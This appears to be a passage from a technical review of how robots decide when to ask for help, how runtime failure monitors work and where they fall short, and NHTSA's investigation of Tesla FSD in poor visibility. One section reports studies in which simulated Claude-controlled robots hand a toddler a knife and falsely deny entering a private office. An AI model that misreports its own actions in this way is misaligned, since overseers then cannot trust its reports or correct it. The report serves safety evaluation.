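This figure is an average over all possible calibration sets. With an unlucky set of 400 cases, the true rate could be as low as about 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold, chosen so that 99% of calibration sets would reach the target. For 400 cases and an error rate of 15%, the threshold is about the 357th smallest value instead of the 341st.

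Tasks with several steps need another adjustment, because errors add up and the steps within a task aren't independent. Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks. They use the lowest score among each task's correct steps, so the error rate applies to the complete sequence.

### Results on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two kinds of real robot, with Google's PaLM 2 as the LLM. In one test, an arm sorted three toy foods according to the preferences of a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The LLM was given only some of these preferences. The target success rate was 75%, and each method had 50 trials. In the other test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects and put them in a drawer or threw them into the right bin, with a target success rate of 85%.

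The KnowNo paper compares its method with a simpler one, Simple Set, which adds options in order of score until their total score passes a chosen level. That level was adjusted so that both methods produced equally many correct plans in simulation, so the fair comparison is how often each method asked for help.

| Test and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
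| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no questions | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no questions | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo reached its target for correct plans in both tests, with fewer questions than Simple Set. However, the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes the robot can carry it out. A question asked beforehand can't detect a fumbled grasp, so the robot also needs an alarm during the movement.

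The robot also asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. These tasks were designed to be ambiguous, so it would probably ask fewer questions in an ordinary household.

A weaker LLM makes a robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues ran the kitchen scenarios with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, without a physical robot, the model tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. Calibration compensated for this bias by keeping more options on the list. The plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases. A deployer who looked only at the success rate would have missed the difference between the two LLMs.

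### When the new home differs from the calibration cases

The argument about ranks fails if the new case comes from a different source. Suppose a deployer calibrates a robot on requests from its own staff, and the threshold excludes the right option 15% of the time. The robot is then placed with a family that has nicknames for its dishes. If the right option now falls below the threshold in 40% of cases, the robot can succeed in at most 60%, and the deployer can't tell from the calculation that the guarantee no longer applies.

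An unfamiliar request does less harm when the LLM spreads its scores over several options, because several then pass the threshold and the robot asks for help. It is more dangerous when the LLM gives a wrong option a high score, because the robot then acts without asking.

Dim light can cause this error. KnowNo relies on the text description to list the relevant objects, which Ren and colleagues name as its main limitation. If the detector misses the metal bowl, the description mentions only one bowl and the instruction no longer looks ambiguous. Such misses are realistic, since the frontier models that La Malfa and colleagues tested correctly mapped only 46% of the visible objects at 1 lux. If two cups are in view and the robot detects each independently with a probability of 46%, it detects both 21% of the time and exactly one 50% of the time. When it detects only one, it would have no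 reason to ask which cup is meant.

The most direct fix is a new calibration set from the place where the robot will work. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect one with its user, who would state their real intentions during calibration. In their experiments, marking the right answers took about 1.5 hours for 400 one-step cases and 4 hours for 400 multi-step tasks. Collecting the cases is the larger burden. At ten requests a day, a household would need 40 days to gather 400, and a set collected in June would contain few dark evenings. The deployer would also have to repeat the calibration after an LLM update, because the scores would change.

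Another repair, weighted conformal prediction, reuses the calibration cases but gives each a weight of Q(x)/P(x), which is how common such a case is in the new home divided by how common it was during calibration. If 10% of the calibration cases were in dim light but half of the new ones are, each dim case counts 5 times and each bright one about 0.56 times. The deployer has to know these proportions, and weighting can't make up for cases that calibration lacked, such as instructions that use a nickname. The threshold also becomes less stable when rare cases get large weights. In this example, 40 of the 400 calibration cases carry half of the total weight.

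A third method, adaptive conformal prediction, keeps changing the error setting while the robot works:

new ε = old ε + γ × (target − error)

Here "error" is 1 if the right option was missing from the list and 0 if it was there, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 0.15 and γ = 0.01, each error lowers ε by 0.0085, so the robot asks more, and each success raises it by 0.0015. These changes balance when errors make up 15% of cases. The method doesn't assume that new cases resemble old ones, but it controls only the long-run average error rate. If the error rate jumped to 40%, lowering ε from 15% to 5% would take at least 40 requests, and some errors would do damage in the meantime. The robot also has to find out about each error, which it won't if a resident puts the wrong bowl back in the cupboard without telling it.

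### ASIMOV-Agentic

KnowNo adds a statistical check to a planning model. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic, introduced with the Gemini Robotics 2 family, instead tests whether a planning model makes safe decisions by itself. The family's planning VLM, Gemini Robotics ER 2, calls the VLA as a tool, much as a chatbot calls a search engine. Parada lists three abilities that the benchmark measures:

- refusing unsafe tool calls involving the VLA
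- predicting whether a task is possible
- requesting human intervention when uncertain

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, add that the model must monitor its surroundings while the VLA works.

These abilities differ even when they all result in the robot not moving. Suppose a user asks for a pot on a high shelf. If the pot is out of reach, the model should report that the task is impossible. If the pot is full of boiling water and a child is standing below, the model should refuse to call the VLA. If there are two pots, it should ask which one the user means. A model that answered "I can't do that" in all three situations would be safe but hardly useful, so a test needs to check the reason as well as the outcome.

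A robot may also need to refuse a clear instruction. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, describe a care-home resident who tells a robot "Give me my insulin". The request is clear, but a robot without authority to give medication should decline, tell the nursing staff and record the exchange. A robot that asks only when several options remain would miss this case, because it would act on a single remaining option even if that option were wrong.

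The launch posts give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic, and the ER 2 model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to a separate safety technical report for the results on "uncertainty resolution". Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. Neither result shows how often the model asks when it should, or how often it asks unnecessarily. A deployer needs both rates, because a model could ask every necessary question simply by asking about every task.

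An earlier version, ASIMOV-2.0, did produce figures for several developers' models. It tested whether models could judge the risk of injury from text and video, and whether they kept to the limits of a particular robot body, such as how far it can reach or how much force it may use. According to Eide and Holt, every major frontier model tested violated those limits in at least 30% of cases, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Models also did better with text than with video, and small models that could run on a robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud, which matters for any deployer whose robot can't depend on a network connection. Eide and Holt use the results to argue for their own certification scheme, and the models date from 2025, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

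Whether a task is possible also depends on the VLA that will carry it out. If a planner has outdated information about the robot's abilities, it may decline tasks the robot could now complete, or attempt ones that a different VLA would fail. Changing either model is therefore a reason to repeat the test.

### Asking too often

A robot asks more questions when it has to be more reliable. If a deployer with 400 calibration cases lowers the permitted error rate from 15% to 1%, KnowNo's threshold moves from the 341st smallest calibration value to the 397th. Only three cases lie beyond it, so a few unusual requests in the calibration set can determine how often the robot interrupts people. If the required success rate is above 400/401, or about 99.75%, no threshold from 400 cases is strict enough, and the robot would have to keep all the options every time.

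*CoFineLLM* (2025) addresses this problem by including conformal prediction in the LLM's fine-tuning, whereas most methods apply it to a finished model. The model learns to give the right option a high score and leave fewer others above the threshold. This reduced requests for help compared with existing methods while preserving the guarantee. The guarantee still assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so fewer questions in the laboratory don't show that the robot will ask for help whenever it should in an unfamiliar home.

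A developer can also ask the LLM directly whether it is certain. When Ren and colleagues tried this, it worked well at some success rates, but the user could not choose the error rate. *AmbiK* (2025), which introduces a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, notes that prompting a model with examples of when to seek help works even when the model's internal probabilities are hidden. This kind of prompting is also the least transparent approach, since nobody can see how close the model was to asking.

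If an LLM's probabilities are hidden, researchers can estimate them by repeating the question. Ren and colleagues asked the LLM the same question 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted how often it chose each option. This took 20 times as much computation. In some cases the LLM never chose the right option, so that option's estimated probability was zero and even a very cautious setting would not have put it on the list.

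Both kinds of error can have serious consequences in surgery. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) describes a system in which several LLMs evaluate an instruction and conformal prediction turns their scores into a decision about whether it is ambiguous. Surgeons use specialised terms and leave much unsaid, so a request that puzzles an outsider may be clear in the operating room. In surgery and at home, whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on what is in the room as well as on the wording.

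### Asking too seldom

A model that stops when it should in a written test may still carry on when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first in writing and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always responded safely and honestly in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the real-world rate should be much lower. The gap between the two settings is more useful than the failure rate because it suggests that good answers to written questions about ambiguity reveal little about whether a robot will ask for clarification.

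The robot's account may not reveal the problem either. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. To find out how often a robot should have asked but didn't, a deployer needs camera recordings as well as the robot's reports.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) offers a way to tell why a model fails to stop. It gives 12 VLMs the same hazardous household instructions in two settings. In one, the model controls a simulated robot and its prompt doesn't mention safety. In the other, it only judges whether the request is risky. If a model recognises the risk but acts anyway, better images won't help, and the developer has to change how the model's risk judgements affect its actions. If it misses the risk in both settings, it may lack knowledge or have failed to detect the hazard. The benchmark also includes safe scenes, which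 would reveal a model that refuses everything.

The same benchmark tests five VLAs, but a VLA that outputs only movements needs a planning model or some other component to ask questions for it. *ConflictVLA-Bench (2026)* tests how VLAs behave when an instruction's premise conflicts with the situation, such as a request to empty a cup that is already empty. Models that largely ignore their instructions, like some of those in the LIBERO-Plus tests, are unlikely to detect the conflict.

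### What a question costs

In Ren and colleagues' kitchen test, asking reduced the number of wrong plans from 38 to 13 per 100 requests and took 67 questions, or about 2.7 for each wrong plan avoided. If answering a question takes someone ten seconds, asking was worthwhile as long as the average wrong plan is worse than losing 27 seconds. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave is certainly worse than that, but putting an apple in the wrong bin may not be.

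For a single decision, the robot should ask when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss from a mistake, exceeds the inconvenience of the question. Suppose the leading option has a 10% chance of being wrong and asking takes ten seconds. If a mistake means a minute of tidying up, acting wastes six seconds on average, so the robot should act. If a mistake means an hour of cleaning and a new microwave, the average loss from acting is equivalent to at least six minutes, so the robot should ask. This rule needs accurate probabilities, which LLM scores often aren't.

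KnowNo applies one threshold to all requests and counts every mistake equally. Its guarantee is an average over requests. If 80% of requests are simple and always succeed, and the other 20% succeed a quarter of the time, the overall success rate is 85%, which meets the target. The failures could all be in requests that involve heat or knives. A deployer can calibrate separately for those tasks and allow a lower error rate, or have the robot confirm them every time. Separate calibration needs its own set of cases, and dangerous requests may be too rare to collect enough of them quickly.

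The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. At the kitchen test's rate of 67 questions per 100 requests, if people answer 5% of the questions wrongly, about three more requests in every 100 go wrong. A household that makes 30 requests a day would hear 20 questions at that rate. People who hear that many may start to agree with whatever the robot suggests first, so extra questions could make the robot less reliable.

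The robot also needs a procedure to follow while it waits. For any exception, Eide and Holt propose that it secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the person responsible and wait, always in that order. If the robot is holding a hot pan, the order of these steps matters more than how it phrases the question.

Their scheme also includes a performance target that could discourage questions. They suggest that a robot in a care home complete at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before it works with more autonomy. That allows one intervention in 400 hours. They present these numbers as proposals without empirical validation. If answering a question counted as an intervention, a robot that guessed would qualify more easily than one that asked. A deployer who adopts such a target should therefore count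 questions separately from rescues.

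## Detecting failure while the robot is moving: SAFE and later monitors

Even after a robot has asked for and received clear instructions, it can drop the cup, or someone can switch off the light while its arm is moving. A runtime monitor is software that follows the robot during a task and raises an alarm when the task seems to be failing. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a monitor for VLAs that several later papers use for comparison. On a real robot, the monitor separated failed runs from successful ones fairly well in familiar tasks, but not much better than chance in new ones.

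### What SAFE reads

A VLA's final step turns its internal features, a long list of numbers, into a movement. SAFE plots these features for π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. In simulation, the features from failed runs of different tasks ended up in the same region of the plot. In one run, they entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE is a small neural network that converts these features into a failure score in less than a millisecond. Training it requires both successful and failed runs. Each run is labeled only with its outcome, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong.

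One version, SAFE-MLP, computes a number between 0 and 1 at each step and adds these numbers up. Training raises the total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs a single score between 0 and 1. Both versions are trained to treat a failed run as a failure from its first step, even if the robot dropped the cup near the end. The network can therefore learn to recognise early warning signs, but also tasks that often fail.

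SAFE-MLP's total also rises during successful runs, so a fixed threshold would be too high early on or too low later. The developers use a form of conformal prediction to set a threshold for each moment:

δₜ = μₜ + hₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful calibration runs at time t, and hₜ is a margin. Suppose the average is 2 and the margin is 1.5 at step 20, so the threshold is 3.5. By step 60, the average is 5 and the margin is 2.5, which raises the threshold to 7.5. A score of 4 would trigger the alarm at step 20 but not at step 60.

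The margins limit false alarms to a chosen share of successful runs, provided that new runs resemble the calibration runs. They don't guarantee that the monitor will catch any given share of failures. When the developers calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of five benchmarks. Moving the robot to a darker room could also push false alarms above that rate.

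### Tests on new tasks

In simulation, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST attempted the ten tasks in LIBERO's long suite, and a reproduction of π0 attempted eight tasks in another simulator. On a real Franka arm, π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs per task. The developers held roughly a quarter of the tasks out of SAFE's training and repeated the tests with different tasks held out.

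The table gives the probability, in percent, that a failed run receives a higher score than a successful one (the area under the ROC curve, or AUC). Guessing gives 50%. The last row is a simpler method that checks whether the features are closer to those of earlier successes or earlier failures.

| Monitor | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
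|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 82.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Comparison with earlier runs | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |

The developers suspect that the real tasks were harder for SAFE because their failures were more varied. SAFE detected an arm that froze and an object that slipped out of the gripper. It had trouble with runs that looked fine until time ran out, which people also recognised as failures only at the end. These tests varied the task, so they don't show how well SAFE works in unfamiliar light.

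### When a clock does as well

Simulators often end a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until the time limit. A monitor that only counts seconds can then look accurate, because few successful runs last long enough to trigger it.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replacing existing monitors with a clock. It compared their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. In a simulated task where a robot pushed a T-shaped block into place, the clock reached 97.1%, while FIPER, a 2025 monitor that checks for unfamiliar images and widely varying actions, reached 71.2%. In 816 new runs with GR00T N1.7, the clock scored 50.0% when every run had the same length and 96.5% when runs ended at success.

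SAFE's developers guarded against this by comparing LIBERO runs only up to the length of the shortest run of the same task, and all real-robot runs of a task had the same length. But Li and colleagues found another shortcut in the LIBERO runs that the developers released. A predictor based only on which task the robot was performing and how often other runs of that task had failed achieved an AUC of 84.3%. This predictor would be useless for a task without earlier runs, so SAFE's results on new tasks are better evidence than its results on familiar ones.

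Elapsed time is still useful for detecting failure. A robot that takes twice as long as usual probably has a problem, but an alarm based on time comes late.

### Measuring how unfamiliar the input is

Another approach needs no failed runs. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure how far a VLA's current features lie from those in its fine-tuning data, using the Mahalanobis distance:

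d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

f is the current set of features, μ is their average in the data, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. For a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 gives d = 3. With many features, d can also be large when each value is ordinary but the combination is rare.

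This distance works well when a robot keeps repeating a failed movement or falls back on a default movement that doesn't fit the scene. A dark image should also give a large distance if all the training images were bright.

If the developer included dark images in training, the distance may stay small. The monitor would then not raise an alarm even when an image lacks the information required for the task, as with the blue and black cups under a red lamp.

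Unfamiliar scenes can also be harmless. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, tested two detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which raised false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful runs. A monitor that flags every new tablecloth or wallpaper becomes less useful as VLAs get better at handling such changes.

### Checking whether actions agree

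A robot usually carries out only the first part of an action chunk before the model computes a new one, so the rest of the old chunk overlaps with the new one. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced STAC, which samples many possible chunks each time and measures how much they differ from the previous samples in the overlap. In SAFE's tests, drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

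VLA-FAIL includes a check that needs less computation, compares single chunks and takes the hand's speed into account. If two plans differ by 5 millimetres while the hand moves 10 millimetres, the mismatch is 0.5, but if the hand moves 200 millimetres, the mismatch is 0.025. A running average keeps 90% of its old value at each update, so one sensible change of plan doesn't trigger the alarm. The averaging also delays the alarm when the robot is failing.

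Such checks detect jerky, indecisive movement well. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), STAC detects 99% of erratic failures. It misses robots that stall or drift steadily in the wrong direction. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either the distance or the mismatch is too large, but it can also miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

Römer and colleagues instead compare two copies of a model. They fine-tune both on the same data in different random orders, then measure how far the copies diverge as they compute a movement for the same situation. A large divergence suggests the data didn't determine what the robot should do. This check raised false alarms in only 19% of successful runs, but it made the model about 1.5 times slower.

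All of these comparisons can miss failures in the dark. If a model has memorised where an object usually stands, as Fei and colleagues concluded from LIBERO-Plus, it may move the hand there regardless of what the camera records. Repeated samples will then agree, each plan will continue the previous one, and two copies of the model trained on the same demonstrations will probably make the same mistake.

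A check designed for lighting has the same weakness. *TipDex-VTLA* (2026) describes a method that relights training images, measures how much a fixed model's actions change, and trains a network to predict this sensitivity from a single image. The paper notes that consistent actions are not necessarily correct. A model that always reaches for the same place would get an excellent score because lighting doesn't affect its actions.

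A VLM watching the robot can detect that a task isn't progressing. The Sentinel monitor combines STAC with a VLM that answers questions about video of the run. Together they detected every failure, with false alarms in 13% of successful runs. But in a dark room, a VLM may be unable to tell whether a cup is in the sink, as the missed objects in DarkQA suggest.

### Light meters and blocked lenses

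A light meter detects darkness directly and needs no training data. When trained at four light levels, Zhai and colleagues' image-only model was fully reliable at 75 lux but not at 40. A robot with the same camera, settings and model could be set to start only at 75 lux or above, and to pause if the light falls below that during a task. The meter has to measure the light where the robot works, since a bright ceiling lamp may leave the inside of a cupboard dark.

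The camera can work as a rough light meter if the software also records exposure time and gain. Image brightness alone is misleading because automatic exposure can produce a bright but noisy image of a dark scene.

A covered or broken camera needs a different check. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tests VLAs with two camera faults, a black image and a frozen one. Software can detect a black image from its average brightness. A frozen image looks normal, but successive raw frames from a working camera are almost never identical because of sensor noise, so a series of identical frames indicates a fault. To find a smear on a wrist camera, the robot can move its hand a few centimetres before starting. The scene should shift in the image while the smear stays in place.

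These checks can't detect a missed grasp in good light, and a light meter can give a normal reading under a bright red lamp. But they need little enough computation to run alongside a learned monitor, and their alarms are easier to act on, since a user who sees "the light is too low" knows what to change.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and fails at 50 of them (5%). Its monitor catches 45 of the failures (90%) and interrupts 95 of the 950 successful runs with false alarms (10%). Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are correct, even though the monitor's balanced accuracy is 90%.

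These rates are realistic. Averaged over the four suites of LIBERO-Plus, VLA-FAIL caught 87% of π0.5's failures and raised false alarms in about 10% of its successful runs. In the object suite, where π0.5 failed in only 12% of runs, fewer than half of the alarms were in runs that failed.

Two other monitors use a VLA's internal features. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fit a linear formula that estimates how much of a task remains, and the monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule. Training it requires only successful runs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor based on sparse features, only a few of which are active at any moment.

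The table applies each monitor's published rates to the same 1,000 tasks, 50 of which fail. The published tests used different robots and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. The detection rate for the two-copy check is calculated from its balanced accuracy of 72% and its false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms, share of successes | Timing | True and false alarms in 1,000 tasks |
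|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, one test | 99% | 3% | typically 10 steps after the failure began | 50 and 29 |
| SAFE-LSTM, rerun by Bhardwaj and colleagues | 72% | 5% | 37% of failures caught by halfway | 36 and 48 |
| Progress Probes | 64% | 5% | 19% of failures caught by halfway | 32 and 48 |
| VLA-FAIL, with π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus | 87% | 10% | only a score that combines timing and accuracy | 44 and 97 |
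| Two-copy check, average of three benchmarks | about 63% | 19% | only a score that combines timing and accuracy | 32 and 181 |

The best result in the table is also the least certain guide to how well a monitor will work in practice. On a real robot, the sparse-feature monitor had a false-alarm rate of 13% and an AUC of 84% (95% interval 64% to 100%). VLA-FAIL caught 89% of π0.5's failures in a real task with a toy kitchen but only 33% in one with a toy mixer. Its threshold for each task was based on only 20 successful runs, so a single unusual run could have caused it to miss more failures.

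Progress Probes did well on most real tasks. But when the robot had to pour coffee beans, the method's AUC for telling failed moments from normal ones was 26%, worse than chance. Versions trained only on other tasks reached 84%. With 20 test runs per task, neither figure is reliable.

For many failures, the alarm comes late or not at all. SAFE-LSTM had detected barely a third of failures by the halfway point, and the sparse-feature monitor typically reacted after the failure had begun. *ActProbe* (2026) reports earlier alarms than SAFE using only the size of the output movements and how well consecutive chunks agree. This would suit a deployer who rents a model and can't access its internal features.

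None of the rates in the table is specific to dim light or noisy sensors. VLA-FAIL and the two-copy check were tested on LIBERO-Plus, but their results are averages over many kinds of perturbation, so they don't show how many failures either monitor would catch as a room gets darker.

If a monitor did remain equally accurate in the dark, a larger share of its alarms would be correct there. In Liu and colleagues' near-dark test, π0 failed in 85% of trials. At that rate, the monitor in the first example would raise 765 true alarms and 15 false ones in 1,000 tasks, and the share of runs with an alarm would rise from 14% to 78%. A sudden increase in the alarm rate therefore suggests that conditions have changed, even when single alarms are unreliable.

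### What to do after an alarm

According to *SAFE*, a robot can respond to an alarm by stopping, backtracking or asking for help. Stopping is usually reasonable for an arm with an empty gripper, but if an arm stops while pouring from a kettle, the water keeps flowing. A humanoid that cuts power to its legs falls over, and a robot helping someone out of a chair can't safely let go.

For a wheeled robot on level ground, stopping is often the safest choice. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) reports that 158 of a VLA's 182 failed attempts involved contact with a hazard. The paper suggests training the model to output a stop command when it is very uncertain about its visual input. This might prevent some collisions, but not those where the model is confidently wrong.

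Backtracking along recorded joint positions doesn't need a camera, so it is useful after the light fails. A person may have stepped into the path since the robot last moved through it, so the robot should move slowly and use force sensors to detect contact. Backtracking also can't undo effects such as a spill.

If the robot is holding a hot pan, Eide and Holt's sequence for exceptions, which starts with securing the load, makes more sense than an immediate stop. But the robot needs a way to secure the pan without relying on the model that just failed. If the alarm was due to darkness, the same VLA would have trouble finding a free spot on the counter. A deployer can choose a resting place in advance and program the movement towards it, with a force sensor to detect when the pan touches the surface.

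The response should also account for false alarms. In the example with 95 of them, stopping for one minute each time would take about an hour and a half. Two thresholds can reduce this delay. The robot slows down and repeats its physical checks at the lower threshold, and interrupts the task only at the higher one. Near people, slowing down early may be justified even if many of the alarms are false.

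There is still little evidence that these monitors prevent harm. *FailureSpot* (2026) presents a method for detecting when a failure begins but leaves intervention and recovery to future work. Li and colleagues conclude that their tests don't establish a benefit from acting on alarms. A deployer would have to measure any benefit by triggering alarms at different points in a task, including with a full cup in the gripper and the lights off, and recording what the robot does next.

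Handing control to a person also takes time. In a 30-second task, an alarm at the halfway point leaves 15 seconds for someone to notice it, understand the situation and take over. A driver may have much less time, which is why the timing of a warning matters in the US investigation of Tesla.

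## Camera-based driving in poor visibility: the US investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is in effect a robot on public roads. It steers, accelerates and brakes a car using cameras and a model trained on recordings from real traffic. More than three million vehicles in the United States have used it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether FSD detects that glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time.

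FSD differs from a robot that follows instructions. The driver enters a destination, so ambiguous wording hardly matters. A car also moves much faster than a robot arm, and stopping in a motorway lane can itself cause a crash. FSD is only partial automation, so the driver has to supervise it constantly and take over when it fails.

A Tesla owner is usually both deployer and user, and has to judge on the road whether the fog is too thick. A company that puts a robot arm into a workshop, by contrast, can measure the light before anyone switches the arm on.

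### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas with FSD engaged had crashed after entering an area with sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one of them had killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). The figures for that stage come from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

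| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimated) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Suspected problem | FSD does not react appropriately to poor visibility | FSD does not detect that poor visibility has impaired it, or does not warn the driver appropriately |

Press reports of 3.2 million vehicles, nine crashes and one death are therefore correct. The number of injuries is less clear. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relies on Reuters, mentions two injury crashes besides the fatal one. NHTSA lists two "injury incidents" but only one injured person, so it may have counted the fatal crash as one of the two.

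Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is not a useful crash rate, because the vehicle count includes every car that has ever had FSD active, even if its owner only tried it for a week. A useful rate would be based on the distance that cars drove with FSD in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in each kind of weather.

The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

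Carmakers have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, often within one or five days of learning about them. NHTSA opened a separate audit because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crash, according to the agency's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). The fatal crash in the visibility investigation happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. The seven-month gap doesn't prove a violation, because the deadline depends on when Tesla learned of the crash.

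NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes ordinary darkness and rain, because headlights and wipers can deal with those. The investigation therefore provides little evidence on how FSD drives on a dark but clear night.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 further requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. The investigation still seems to be open. A Chinese car column treated it as current on 5 December 2026 and mentioned no recall (试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*), but this is weak evidence because the article carries a notice that AI generated it from public information.

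### What NHTSA has found so far

When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer provide a usable picture. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

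Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is the same kind of error as the missed objects in DarkQA, and it is especially dangerous in a car that a person supervises. An attentive driver may notice when a vehicle disappears from FSD's screen, but nothing on the screen changes if FSD never detected the vehicle.

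Tesla began to develop an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. The timing suggests that the report prompted the update. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The analysis implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

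NHTSA says this raises "concerns", but it has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect. An engineering analysis typically precedes a recall, as Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* points out, but the agency can also close the analysis without one.

### How early a warning has to come

Much of the July letter deals with time. NHTSA wants to know how long FSD takes to recognise fog or glare after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the moment FSD switches itself off. Simple arithmetic shows why these intervals matter. A car at speed v, whose driver needs a time t to react and then brakes with deceleration a, stops after a distance of

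d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, towards a stationary lorry. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to notice the warning, look up and brake, the car covers 69 metres before it starts to slow down. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 55 metres. The warning therefore has to come about 125 metres before the lorry, which is 4.5 seconds away at that speed. Each second the software takes to recognise the fog adds 28 metres to the distance needed.

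In fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. If that distance is 150 metres, the lorry keeps only about 8% of its contrast at 125 metres and 22% at 75 metres. If the system waited to warn the driver until it could detect the lorry at 75 metres, the driver would have 2.7 seconds to respond. The system therefore has to warn about the fog before it detects anything in it.

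Glare can come on faster, for example when a car rounds a bend into a low sun. A camera pixel can hold only a limited charge, and once it is full, more light doesn't change its reading. A white lorry and the bright sky behind it then produce the same maximum value. A shorter exposure can prevent this, but it makes the shaded parts of the road darker and noisier in the image.

Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that its new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation from glare, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation. If this means that the model receives the sensor's raw readings instead of processed images, it could well help, because raw readings usually distinguish more levels of brightness than the 256 in an ordinary image file. It could not restore detail in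 saturated pixels, and it would do little about fog, which scatters the light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked for the test results and for an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

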